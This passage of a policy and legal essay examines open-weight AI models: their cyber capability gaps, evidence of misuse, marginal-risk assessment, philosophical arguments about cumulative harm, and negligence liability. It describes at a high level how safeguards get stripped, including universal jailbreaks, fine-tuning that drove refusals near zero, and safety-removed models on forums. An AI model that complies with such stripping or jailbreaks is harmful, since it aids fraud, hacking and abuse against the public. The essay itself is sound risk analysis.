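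The network test is the more realistic of the two, but AISI gives it less weight because it has only a few such simulations. The simulations also have no human defenders, so they are easier to attack than a well-run company would be. But AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), then tested Kimi K3, a model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before the planned release of its weights. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that it performed well below the most recent closed models. On the same simulated network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, according to The Decoder. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

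The newest estimate of the cyber gap is from October 2026. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry compares GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, with closed models, using an index that the research group Epoch AI builds from several cybersecurity tests. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3 scored 160, between two closed OpenAI models from March and April that scored 157 and 162. They warn that some of the scores rest on only a few tests. Epoch and AISI also used different methods, so the difference between AISI's estimate of four to seven months and Epoch's of six to seven is not good evidence that the gap is widening.

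Open-weight models are closer to closed ones in general ability than in hacking. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the best of them 93 days behind on 3 December. The Decoder suggests why their hacking ability might lag further. An American official has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the answers of a closed Anthropic model. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so those answers would contain little about hacking. If that is right, a closed developer's safeguards can indirectly limit a competitor's open-weight model, at least for a while.

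Closed models have meanwhile become more capable. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into its hardest simulated network in every completed run. That network has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the public can't get the same results just by asking. If open-weight models stayed six or seven months behind, one of similar ability would arrive in the first half of 2027, and anyone could run it without those safeguards. But AISI says it is uncertain whether the gap will change.

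What has happened so far doesn't settle how much harm would follow if criminals or hostile states obtained a highly capable model. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the podcast host Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if such groups obtained it. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) quotes him as an example of exaggeration. Nathan Lambert, who also co-wrote *The ATOM Report*, had argued a few weeks earlier that GLM-5.3 had reached the same level as Mythos, and that over a month after GLM-5.3's release there was little public evidence that much had changed. He concluded that an accidental release of Mythos would have been more or less fine.

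A rush of disclosures of critical flaws in widely used software followed, along with more reports of hacks, in what people in the industry call Black October. Lambert now largely stands by his argument, but he is nervous about it and doubts that "fine" is the right word. The disclosures are hard to interpret, because no one can tell from a newly discovered flaw which model found it, or whether an attacker or a defender was using the model. His comparison also slightly favors his own side, since Mythos Preview scored 165 on Epoch's cyber index and GLM-5.3 scored 160. So the prediction of disaster has not yet been fully tested.

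There is better evidence that GLM-5.3 could do damage. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) had it attack Firefox, and it produced working exploits for six releases at roughly $1,000 each. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in a later *Epoch Brief*, stress that this was a controlled test. Lambert points out that finding an exploit is only one stage of an attack, and several other things have to go right for the attacker before anyone is harmed.

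None of these results required a modified model. The open-weight models AISI tested refused few requests, and Kimi K3 helped develop exploits without refusing. A criminal hacker who downloads one of these models may therefore not need anyone to modify it, unlike the customer in the fraud case, who benefited from a hobbyist's earlier work. For harm from hacking, the developer's choice about what to release matters more than anything a modifier does afterwards.

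There is even less evidence on biological weapons. Nobody has publicly traced a biological attack to an open-weight model, modified or otherwise. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocks fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models used for comparison, but counting refusals doesn't show whether the answers would help someone do anything dangerous. The concern is that a single successful attack could kill many people, so the fact that there has been no known attack so far is only weak reassurance.

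### The same harms from closed services

Closed services have caused, or could cause, most of the harms above. Apple threatened to remove Grok, xAI's chatbot, from its App Store over sexualised deepfakes, according to an NBC News report cited in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026). Prompts can also bypass closed models' safeguards. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, prompts that do this on many different subjects, in closed models by xAI and Google.

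Builders of dubious applications don't insist on open weights either. Of the 52 web applications in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, 71% also offered models that were closed or still had their safeguards. Even a complete ban on safety-removed models would leave such businesses with other models to offer, although perhaps not the ones their customers want.

The owners of closed services can respond once somebody discovers the harm, but no one has similar control over the 202 models on the dark-web forum.

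The known cyberattacks in which AI did most of the work involve closed models, which until recently were the only ones good enough. By contrast, the abuse-imagery offenders whom the IWF watches mainly want privacy, and they accept somewhat worse models to get it. As open-weight models improve, hackers will have to give up less capability for the same privacy, so past cyberattacks are a poor guide to which models they will choose next.

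### What the evidence leaves out

Anthropic could report the spying campaign because the attackers' requests passed through its computers. If the attackers had run GLM-5.3 on their own machines, no AI company would have been able to notice. Investigators would have had to work out from the traces of the attack that an AI model was involved, and then which one. The known incidents therefore over-represent closed models by an unknown amount. The IWF has the same difficulty with offenders who work offline or trade files over encrypted networks, and believes that it cannot see a substantial proportion of AI abuse imagery.

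Accidental harm is even harder to detect. There seems to be no documented case like the clinic's. Such cases may be rare, or they may go unrecognised, because a hospital would record the patient's internal bleeding as a reaction between two medicines, and the clinic might never learn that the software firm had changed the model.

Most of the figures also lack a denominator. Hawkins and colleagues know how often people downloaded celebrity models, but not how many sexual images resulted or how many other images people made with the same tools. The IWF says that AI material is still a small proportion of what its analysts deal with. For fraud, none of these studies estimates what share of scams involve a language model, or what share of those involve a modified open-weight one. Without such figures, nobody can say how much less harm there would be if modified models disappeared.

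Many of the people who publish this evidence have an interest in what it shows. The IWF released its 2025 total alongside a poll in which 82% of British adults wanted the government to make sure that "uncensored" AI systems are safe by design. Booz Allen urges the United States to build up AI for attack and defence, work it could expect to be paid for. Lambert favours open models and says he is not a cyber expert. Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it competes with companies that give their weights away. It also published the best-known report of an AI-run attack, though the misused model in that report was its own.

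## How much difference one release makes

If the laboratory in the fraud case had never released its model, the fraudster might still have cheated some of the same people. Romance fraud is older than language models, and he could have downloaded a competitor's model or talked a closed chatbot into helping him. Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what people could do with existing tools. It seems a fair measure of how much a laboratory has to answer for, and developers increasingly use it to decide what they may publish. It works much better for judging one release than a long series of them.

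### Measuring what a release adds

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) adapts a six-step method from computer security to open-weight models. For romance fraud, an assessor would begin by naming the threat and the people behind it, because a lone fraudster has different needs from a criminal business with forty staff. The next two steps establish how much of this fraud happens without open-weight models and what already protects people from it, such as banks that query odd transfers and dating sites that delete fake profiles.

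The assessor can then estimate what the model adds. Suppose a fraudster can keep up five fake romances by hand and fifty with the new model. The model seems to add forty-five, but if he could already manage forty with a closed chatbot, it adds only ten. If banks also stop most of the payments, few of those ten end in a loss. The estimate therefore depends heavily on what the assessor counts as already available. The last two steps are to ask how easily defenders could adapt and to state the assumptions and doubts behind the estimate.

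Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found the analysis incomplete in six. They also assessed two threats themselves. They judged the marginal risk low for finding software flaws automatically, since hackers had used automated tools for years and defenders could use the same models. They judged it considerable for sexual deepfakes, because models fine-tuned to depict one person are easy for unskilled people to use. The assessment of software flaws dates from early 2024 and would need redoing now that GLM-5.3 has produced working exploits for Firefox.

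The *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025) described a high-level consensus that people should judge openness by its marginal risk. Kapoor and colleagues had been more cautious about the method, noting that it gives no way to weigh risks against benefits and can't cover threats that nobody has thought of.

### OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss

The fullest published example is OpenAI's work before it released gpt-oss-120b and a smaller companion model in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) explain in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that earlier developers had mostly reported how often their models refused unsafe requests, which describes the model as released, whereas an attacker would modify it. So the researchers attacked their own model before release, simulating an attacker who had expert staff and a seven-figure computing budget but could not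 train a comparable model from scratch.

They began by rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without damaging its general abilities. They then trained one version, which had a web browser, on specialist biology data, and another on 264 hacking puzzles. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives two questions the tests had to answer. The first was whether an attacker could bring the model up to the level OpenAI calls "High", which in biology means giving a novice real help in making a known biological threat. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology.

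Wallace and colleagues compared the modified gpt-oss with three open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, and with OpenAI's closed model o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below High. In biology, the modified gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. It was generally slightly better than the other open-weight models. On tests run with SecureBio, an outside nonprofit, it scored about three to five points more than DeepSeek's model. In hacking, the extra training barely helped, and no model completed any simulated network attacks without hints. OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that the model did not reach High in either field, and the company published the weights.

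The comparison was uneven because only gpt-oss had the malicious training. Its competitors would presumably have scored higher with the same treatment, so the tests probably erred on the side of caution by exaggerating how much gpt-oss added. More seriously, some scores were uncertain by several points, about as much as the lead over DeepSeek. The researchers also treated test scores as the only thing that mattered, although a model that is easier to modify might do more harm at the same score. They tested only biology and hacking, so a laboratory that copied the procedure exactly would learn nothing about romance fraud.

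Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel object in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that OpenAI measured itself against a "moving target" and without external oversight. SecureBio took part in the tests, which partly answers the second objection, but OpenAI still made the decision alone. Petropoulos et al. add that within weeks DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without presenting comparable evaluations.

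### What developers compare themselves with now

There is still no agreed baseline. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that developers variously compare new models with human performance, the world at some earlier date, their own previous model and competitors' models.

The last of these is the most contentious. Thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks as of October 2025, and *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six referred to competitors' models, explicitly or implicitly. OpenAI's framework, for instance, lets it relax its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided that overall risk does not meaningfully rise and OpenAI remains more protective than the other developer. *Evaluating AI Providers'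 Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives Google DeepMind a lower score because of a similar provision.

Other industries also use comparisons. Under one principle of European transport regulation, a new system must be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. That standard gets stricter over time because trains tend to get safer, whereas a comparison with the best open-weight model gets looser as that model becomes more capable, including at harmful tasks. Williams and colleagues doubt that an aviation company could persuade a regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

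The framework that Z.AI wrote with Concordia AI in November 2026 bases the amount of testing an open-weight model needs on how it compares with the best closed models. Tse and colleagues want outside audits and the most intensive evaluation for a model that exceeds them, standard tests for one that equals them, and lighter checks for one well below. Z.AI gave vetted security partners access to GLM-5.3 first, then widened access, and published the weights last. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes a broader test for its Inkling models, which covers both the safety of the model and the world's readiness for it.

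How far an open-weight model trails the closed ones has become a worse guide to its risk since gpt-oss. In 2025, a model weaker than o3 was also below High, because o3 was. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in that family as High in both biology and cybersecurity, and in September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* put Astra in the top category, Critical, for cybersecurity. An open-weight model could now be well behind the closed ones and still reach High, the level gpt-oss had to stay below. Tse and colleagues partly address this, because they would also suspend the release of any model that crosses certain fixed red lines, whatever its competitors can do.

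### How small increases add up

Suppose fraudsters cheat 1,000 people a year, and a developer may release a model only if it raises that number by no more than 5%. Ten developers release models one after another, and each release raises the number of victims by 2%. The first takes it to 1,020, the second to about 1,040 and the tenth to about 1,219. Each release stays within the 5% limit, but together they raise the number of victims by about 22%.

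The figures are invented, and real releases wouldn't follow them so neatly. Fraudsters may switch from an old model to a new one without adding to the total, or better defences may reduce it. A criminal can also get more from two models together than from either alone, which would make the total rise faster. Still, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that increases that look acceptable can compound, and Wallace and colleagues give the same warning about releases like their own. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) goes further and rejects using comparisons with earlier releases to justify publishing weights, because nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once the total turns out to be too high.

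One solution is to measure every release against the same baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a baseline that includes the riskiest models already available with one fixed at, for example, the technology of 2023. If the baseline is fixed at 1,000 frauds and the limit at 1,050, the first two releases pass and the third fails.

This stops the creep, but the third developer has to hold back its model even though it adds no more risk than either of the first two did. Later, even a model that adds no risk might fail because the total is already close to the limit, and the public would lose a useful model without becoming any safer. The fixed baseline also gets harder to estimate every year. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) estimates risk without language models from historical rates, past cases and expert review,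 and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) does so for several kinds of attack, including phishing. That is feasible while people remember how criminals worked without AI. By 2030, estimates of how much fraud there would have been without AI will be mostly guesswork, since banking and online dating will have changed as well.

The other solution is a joint budget, in which the ten developers could share an allowance of 50 extra frauds a year, or five each. Each release would exceed an equal share, but any two would fit within the whole budget, so developers would need a way to queue for shares or trade them. They would also need a common unit of harm and tests that can detect a change of half a percent, whereas the gpt-oss tests could not reliably distinguish models several points apart. *CENTRY* (2026) proposes a risk budget for the components of a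 single AI system, which is easier because one owner can decide how to divide it. Nobody has that authority over developers in both China and the United States. An open-weight release would also use up its part of the budget permanently, whereas the owner of a closed model could free some of the budget by withdrawing the model.

A less demanding compromise is for developers to keep judging each release by what it adds, but also publish the total increase in risk over the fixed baseline, without using that total to block releases. Tse and colleagues suggest something close to this when they ask developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend calls for a different threshold. This would not stop the tenth developer from releasing a model, but it would make the accumulated increase harder for all ten to overlook.

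### "If I do not release it, someone else will"

The laboratory and the hobbyist could both argue that their release adds no risk because criminals could use other models instead. Whether that is true depends on how good the substitutes are. Williams and colleagues list three conditions that must hold for a company to add no misuse risk when it lowers its safeguards to a competitor's level. Criminals must know about the alternative, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from having both. These conditions apply equally well to publishing a model.

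The defence that someone else will release a similar model anyway is weaker if the laboratory's model is the best that anyone can download. A competitor may publish an equal one in six months, but six months is long enough for banks to change their checks and for software firms to repair flaws, so the delay would still help. The defence is much stronger if the model is mediocre, because people can already download others that are as good.

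Developers can also make the prediction come true by acting on it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns that if companies take into account the models they expect from competitors, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. All ten developers in the example might have held back if each had trusted the other nine to do the same.

The hobbyist has a stronger case than most laboratories that his release made little difference. More than a thousand accounts have published models with their safeguards removed, and the chat firm could have picked one of those. But the firm used his because a compressed copy was easy to install, and a model that never breaks character suits a romance fraudster unusually well. Another model might have been slightly less useful for fraud.

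The defence fails almost completely for accidents. Williams and colleagues point out that the risk of bad health advice grows with the number of people exposed to it. The existence of other careless medical models does not make the patient in the clinic case any safer, because she was never going to use them.

The forum post *marginal risk is bs* attacks the whole idea of marginal risk by comparing AI developers to a virus laboratory so insecure that it has a 1% chance of starting a pandemic each month. The comparison doesn't quite work, because marginal assessment goes wrong when harms overlap. If the laboratory's leaks are independent of everyone else's, it adds very nearly the full 1%, however careless the others are, and anyone honestly assessing its marginal risk would condemn it.

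### Harm with more than enough causes

Philosophers call a harm overdetermined when there were more than enough causes to produce it. A comment on the same post gives the example of three developers, each independently 80% likely to cause a disaster. Together they make a disaster 99.2% likely. Removing any one of them would lower the probability to 96%, so each can truthfully say that it adds only 3.2 percentage points. These contributions add up to 9.6 points, which leaves about nine-tenths of the risk not attributed to any developer.

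The poisoned lake in van de Poel and Sand's example is overdetermined too. Williams and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a man works at five asbestos mines and exposure at any two is enough to make him fatally ill. Some courts would hold every mine liable.

Derek Parfit, in his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*, argued that an act can be wrong even if it harms nobody by itself, because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. To exclude bystanders, he counted only the smallest group who would have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently. That group is hard to identify in the fraud case. Leaving closed services aside, it might be the few developers whose models are good enough to use for the fraud, since the modifiers would have had nothing to modify without those models. That group would include the laboratory but not the hobbyist.

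It would be odd to excuse the hobbyist merely because modifiers outnumber developers. If we take the base models as given, the group becomes everyone who published a suitable modified version, including him. His case also differs from that of the people who poisoned the lake, whose portions all mixed in the water. The fraudster used the hobbyist's model and none of the substitutes, so the hobbyist did contribute to this fraud, even if somebody else could have taken his place.

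### Contributions too small to notice

Parfit also imagined a thousand torturers and a thousand victims. Each torturer presses a button once, which increases every victim's pain by an amount too small to feel. By the end all the victims are in agony, yet no torturer has made anyone's pain noticeably worse. Parfit thought they all acted wrongly, and few readers disagree.

The laboratory differs from these torturers because each additional victim notices the harm. In the ten-release example, a 2% increase means about twenty more people are cheated every year, which looks negligible only as a percentage. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends stating increases in absolute terms because 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more from shark attacks. The hobbyist is more like the torturers. His upload adds about 0.03% to the 3,471 original safety-removed models that 10a Labs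 counted, and it may add no victims.

In the 2011 paper *Do I Make a Difference?*, Shelly Kagan argued that tiny contributions matter because any of them might be the one that changes the outcome. If a butcher orders 25 more chickens whenever he has sold 25, most customers change nothing, but one in 25 triggers the whole order. On average, each purchase leads to the death of one chicken. Kagan thought the torturers' case works the same way. If someone asks a victim after every press how bad the pain is, at some point the answer must change, so at least one press made a difference.

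Julia Nefsky replied in the same year that people can give a different answer about their pain without feeling any different. There may be no single press that turns mild pain into severe pain, just as no single grain turns a few grains of sand into a heap. If so, the torturer has no chance of causing that change with one press, and Kagan's calculation fails because it depends on that chance.

This disagreement matters less for fraud than for pain, because people are either cheated or not. Suppose the hobbyist's upload has one chance in a thousand of starting a gang that cheats fifty people. The expected number of victims is then one twentieth. That might be enough to oblige him to spend an evening thinking about misuse, but it is less clear that this expected harm outweighs the pleasure his model gives writers of dark fiction.

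But the chance could also be zero. Mark Budolfson objects to Kagan's approach on the grounds that real supply chains have slack, so a butcher who throws away unsold chickens may order the same number whatever one customer does. The supply of modified models also has a lot of slack. One fewer among thousands might not change any fraudster's plans, in which case expected harm gives the hobbyist no reason to withhold the model.

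Nefsky proposed a different test in 2017. She argued that people can have a reason to act even if they will make no difference, as long as the outcome is still undecided and acts like theirs could help decide it. A laboratory about to publish the most capable open-weight model so far passes this test easily, because nobody can yet download anything as good. The hobbyist's decision not to upload probably fails it, because so many people already have similar models. He could still help by telling the volunteer who compresses his model what the fine-tuning changed, so that the chat firm knows what it is installing.

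## Fault liability: reasonable care and causation

Even if the hobbyist's upload made little difference to the supply of models, a person injured through it could still sue him. The claim would most likely be negligence, the broadest tort. A tort is a civil wrong for which an injured person can seek compensation. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) calls negligence the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing American law.

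To win, the claimant must prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care, that he broke it by being careless, that his carelessness was a factual cause of her harm, that the harm was foreseeable, and that courts award compensation for that kind of damage. The victim in the fraud case has trouble proving the early elements.

### Duty and damage

Everyone has a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property. An article in Lawfare points out that this duty does not depend on a contract. Developers owe it to anyone they foreseeably put at risk, and it covers how they develop, store and release a model. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) describes the same duty for people who modify models. So the laboratory, the software firm and the clinic probably all owe the patient some care. Open licences almost always disclaim liability, as Nobel,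 Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) note in *Untangling AI Openness*, but the patient never accepted such a licence. The disclaimer is more likely to matter if the software firm tries to make the laboratory pay part of the patient's compensation.

The fraud victim has lost only money, and courts recognise a duty to protect strangers from purely financial loss in few circumstances. Her negligence claim against the laboratory, the hobbyist, the platform or the chat firm would therefore probably fail, however careless they were. She can sue the fraudster for deceit, but to recover anything she would have to find him while he still has some of the money. Courts restrict claims for emotional injury in a similar way. This matters for victims of sexual deepfakes, which usually cause distress without physical injury and for which there is much better evidence than for AI-assisted fraud. Victims may be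 able to sue the person who made the image under other torts, but those torts are less likely to cover the people who supplied the model.

Ramakrishnan calls this gap a "remedial black hole" and proposes that courts recognise a duty to take care not to release AI agents that do things which would be crimes or intentional torts if a person did them. One of Ramakrishnan's examples is an AI sales agent that malfunctions and defrauds a customer. The case of a criminal using a model for fraud is harder, because the model did what the criminal told it to do.

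Courts can also rule that a whole class of defendants has no duty. Car dealers don't have to check whether their customers have valid driving licences, even though some will foreseeably crash. A platform with more than three million models could ask for a similar ruling that it has no duty to check uploads. In the United States it might also rely on Section 230, a federal statute that protects online services from many claims over what their users post, but it is unclear whether the statute covers model weights.

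### What counts as careless

The patient has a physical injury, so her case moves on to the remaining elements. To see how those elements apply to the fraud case, suppose the fraudster also persuades his victim to meet him, then robs and injures her.

A court decides whether someone was careless by comparing their conduct with what a reasonable person in their position would have done. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that professional developers should meet the standard of a prudent expert, and treats brittle safeguards as evidence that they did not. Nearly every open-weight release would fail a strict version of this test because, as Ramakrishnan notes, nobody has yet built safeguards that modifiers can't remove. It seems fairer to compare a developer with the best that others could do at the time.

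In the clinic case, the software firm looks most careless because it tuned a model to answer patients and never checked whether the model still asked about other medicines. Suppose an afternoon of testing costs $1,000 and a serious bleed costs a patient $100,000. The test is worth doing if it prevents more than one such injury for every hundred models tested. The clinic should probably have asked the firm what it had tested. Nobel and colleagues suggest that courts could require people who deploy models to read model cards and reports of known weaknesses, and could expect more care where more is at stake. They say it is currently unclear when publishing such documents creates a duty to read them.

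The laboratory's fault, if any, is harder to identify. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer that supplies its weights to a university, which carelessly fine-tunes them into a diagnostic tool that misdiagnoses a patient. The university may well be liable, but it is hard to see why the developer should be, unless it had reason to expect carelessness. The laboratory in the clinic case didn't know the software firm existed. The patient's best argument is that researchers had known since 2023 that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken safeguards, so the laboratory should have warned modifiers to test for this. The platform had no reason to suspect a model trained on polite replies to patients.

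In the altered fraud case, the chat firm is the most exposed to liability. It gave paying strangers a model that never breaks character and apparently monitored none of the conversations, although they passed through its system. The hobbyist could have added a sentence to his model card warning that his version will also stay in character when used for a real deception. The platform would be more exposed if it had ignored complaints about that model.

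A claimant may know that a model behaved badly without knowing what its maker did wrong. Ramakrishnan would let a jury infer carelessness from a clear malfunction, with no other evidence. This works well against a company that runs its own chatbot. When others have modified the model, a bad answer suggests that somebody was careless but does not show who, so the claimant would still need to compare the original model with the modified version.

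### The Hand formula

In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed reasonable care as a formula, in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour and sank while its attendant was ashore. He reasoned that the owner was careless if the burden of adequate precautions (B) was less than the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the loss it would cause (L). *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) notes that scholars still debate this definition. American juries seldom hear it, because judges usually ask them what a reasonably careful person would have done. But the formula is useful for working out how much a developer should spend on precautions for a model that many other people will modify.

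Suppose the laboratory could spend $200,000 on making its model's caution about medicines survive ordinary fine-tuning. For each derivative, this would cut the chance of a $10 million loss by 0.1 percentage points. P here is the reduction in risk, because a precaution deserves credit only for the harm it prevents. For one derivative the saving is:

0.001 × $10,000,000 = $10,000

That is a twentieth of the cost, so it seems reasonable not to bother. But if people make fifty derivatives and the precaution works equally well in all of them, the saving is:

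50 × $10,000 = $500,000

Now it seems careless not to spend the money.

The patient used only one of the fifty derivatives, so the laboratory's lawyers would argue for the smaller sum. A court would more likely use the larger sum, because it judges a decision by all the risks that were foreseeable at the time, and the laboratory's single decision affected all fifty derivatives. Similarly, a railway that leaves a crossing without a gate can't defend itself by counting only the risk to the driver its train hit. The software firm made only one derivative, so a court would not expect it to spend $200,000 to save $10,000, though it would still expect the afternoon of testing.

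The larger sum depends on how many derivatives the laboratory could foresee and in how many the precaution would have worked. The precaution breaks even if it works in twenty derivatives. If modifiers deliberately removed the model's caution from 31 of the fifty, the precaution would help in only 19, and the saving would fall to $190,000. It also makes little sense to multiply the saving by every derivative that exists. Hugging Face counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen, and applying the same figures to all of them would give a saving of $1.5 billion, which implies that the precaution prevented about 151 losses of $10 million each. Most derivatives have few users, and many have nothing to do with medicine, so a claimant would need evidence about the ones that people use for medical purposes.

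### Counting the benefits of openness

The burden of a precaution can include what other people lose because of it. Ramakrishnan considers this the main advantage of negligence over stricter rules, because a court can consider benefits that the developer isn't paid for.

Open release has several benefits. Researchers who study how a model works internally usually need its weights, which they can't get if the model is available only through a company's servers. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) adds that businesses can inspect an open model for hidden faults before relying on it, adapt it to their own field, and use it without sharing their data with the developer. Nobel and colleagues cite a study of difficult cases from a Boston teaching hospital, in which Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 suggested diagnoses about as well as leading closed models.

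Open release may also prevent a few companies from controlling a technology that everyone else depends on, though this benefit is less certain. Nobel and colleagues point out that a company can publish weights and still keep its customers dependent on its cloud services and expertise. They also note that an open model is as available to a hostile state as to a start-up.

How much these benefits help the laboratory depends on which precaution it failed to take, and the claimant chooses which failure to allege. If the patient argues that the laboratory should never have published the weights, a court has to weigh her injury against all the lost research, privacy and competition, and she will probably lose. If she argues that it should have published a warning and fifty test questions about doses, those benefits don't help the laboratory, because the weights would have been just as open. The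 $200,000 precaution could reduce some of the benefits by making the model harder to adapt. It saves $300,000 more than it costs, so it is still worth taking unless people lose more than $300,000 in other uses as a result.

Nobody can estimate the benefits of openness very accurately. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* warns against letting developers claim that they can predict the good their models will do but not the harm.

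### Causes and later wrongdoers

The patient must also show that the carelessness caused her harm. Courts usually ask whether the harm would have happened but for the particular thing the defendant did wrong. Against the software firm, she would argue that a test would have revealed the problem, that the firm would have fixed it, and that she would not have taken the painkiller if the model had told her to ring a pharmacist. Against the laboratory, she must show that the software firm would have read and acted on a warning about fine-tuning, which is much more speculative.

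In the altered fraud case, the hobbyist would say that the criminal could have found another model. A court would want evidence about this criminal and this victim, such as whether the criminal had tried other models and given up. It would also need to know which model the criminal used, which researchers couldn't establish for the Muah.AI prompts. Nobel and colleagues expect that claimants will often be unable to trace a harm to one person once a model has spread.

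Foreseeability limits liability to the kinds of harm that made the conduct careless. A drug interaction is the obvious danger of a medical chatbot that has stopped asking about other drugs, so the patient can easily meet this requirement. Cases are more complicated when someone commits a crime between the carelessness and the harm. The crime may be a superseding cause, or *novus actus interveniens*, which is a later act that relieves an earlier defendant of liability.

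A later crime does not always break the chain of causation. In a 1948 English case, a decorator working alone in a house went out to buy wallpaper and left the front door unlocked. A thief took a diamond bracelet. The court held the decorator liable because theft was exactly the risk that made leaving the door unlocked careless. American courts reason similarly. A crime is more likely to break the chain if it has little to do with the danger the defendant should have guarded against.

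*The AI Criminal Mastermind* applies this to a developer who argues that a user broke the chain of causation by bypassing the model's safeguards. The paper would accept that defence only for sophisticated attacks, because otherwise developers could install weak safeguards and blame anyone who defeated them. Removing an open-weight model's refusals now takes so little sophistication that a laboratory can hardly call it unforeseeable. But the claimant still has to show that the laboratory was careless to release the model despite that risk.

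Nobel and colleagues describe another defence, that a developer who has given up control of a model can't be at fault for failing to control it. They find it paradoxical that the least reversible kind of release may therefore carry the least legal risk. The defence works against a complaint that the developer failed to monitor somebody's private copy, but not against a complaint about the decision to release the model. Some people in the industry apparently believe developers should never be liable for misuse. Ramakrishnan rejects that view as indefensible but does not say exactly where developers' liability should end.

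In 2025, the US Supreme Court ruled on Mexico's lawsuit against American gun manufacturers over weapons that reached drug cartels. The Transnational Litigation Blog's *Smith & Wesson Brands v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* reports that the Court found it unnecessary to consider how closely the manufacturers' conduct had to be connected to the harm, because it decided the case on another ground.

### Helping someone else do wrong

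The victim in the original fraud case could instead claim that the people upstream aided and abetted the fraud. Someone who knowingly helps a fraudster can be liable for the money the victim loses, so this claim would avoid the rule about financial loss. But she would have to prove conduct much worse than carelessness, as three recent Supreme Court decisions show.

In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), victims of an Islamic State attack sued several social media companies, alleging that they knew the group was using their platforms to recruit and raise money but failed to remove it. According to the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism*, the Court required "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing", and worried that a looser test would make ordinary merchants liable for any misuse of their goods. The claim failed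 because the companies had treated the group like any other user.

Mexico's claim in *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* failed for similar reasons. *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2025) reproduces much of the opinion. The Court accepted that the manufacturers knew some dealers sold guns to traffickers. But Mexico had not identified particular illegal sales that the manufacturers assisted, and the manufacturers sold to independent distributors, who supplied the dealers. Failing to stop a crime rarely counts as aiding it unless the defendant has a separate duty to act.

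The Court contrasted this with a mail-order pharmacy that it had held criminally liable in 1943. An average doctor needed at most 400 morphine tablets a year, but the pharmacy was selling one small-town doctor 5,000 to 6,000 a month, each twice as strong. It gave him discounts on his biggest orders and pressed him to buy more, even though officials had warned it that it was supplying lawbreaking doctors.

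The most recent ruling is *Cox v. Sony*, from March 2026. Music companies had sent the internet provider Cox 163,148 notices about connections used for illegal copying, and a jury awarded them $1 billion. The Supreme Court overturned the verdict. The majority held that a provider is liable for a customer's copyright infringement only if it intended that infringement (full opinion on FindLaw). A copyright owner can prove intent only by showing that the provider encouraged infringement or offered a service tailored to it. Knowing that some customers will infringe is not enough. The decision applies only to copyright, but in *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), the Congressional Research Service expects it to make suits harder to win against other companies whose tools people use to infringe, including makers of generative AI.

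Two justices agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority's rule was too narrow. They would have applied ordinary aiding-and-abetting law, which lets a court infer intent if the defendant was practically certain what would follow. Their example is someone who hands over a gun knowing the recipient will shoot a person with it.

None of this helps the fraud victim much, because the laboratory, the hobbyist and the platform offered the same files to everyone and knew nothing about her fraudster. The chat firm would risk liability only if it had learned what this customer was doing and kept helping him. The seller who advertised WormGPT on a criminal forum looks more like the pharmacy. The makers of the adapters trained on photographs of Olivia's abuse are the most exposed to liability, because those adapters have no lawful use.

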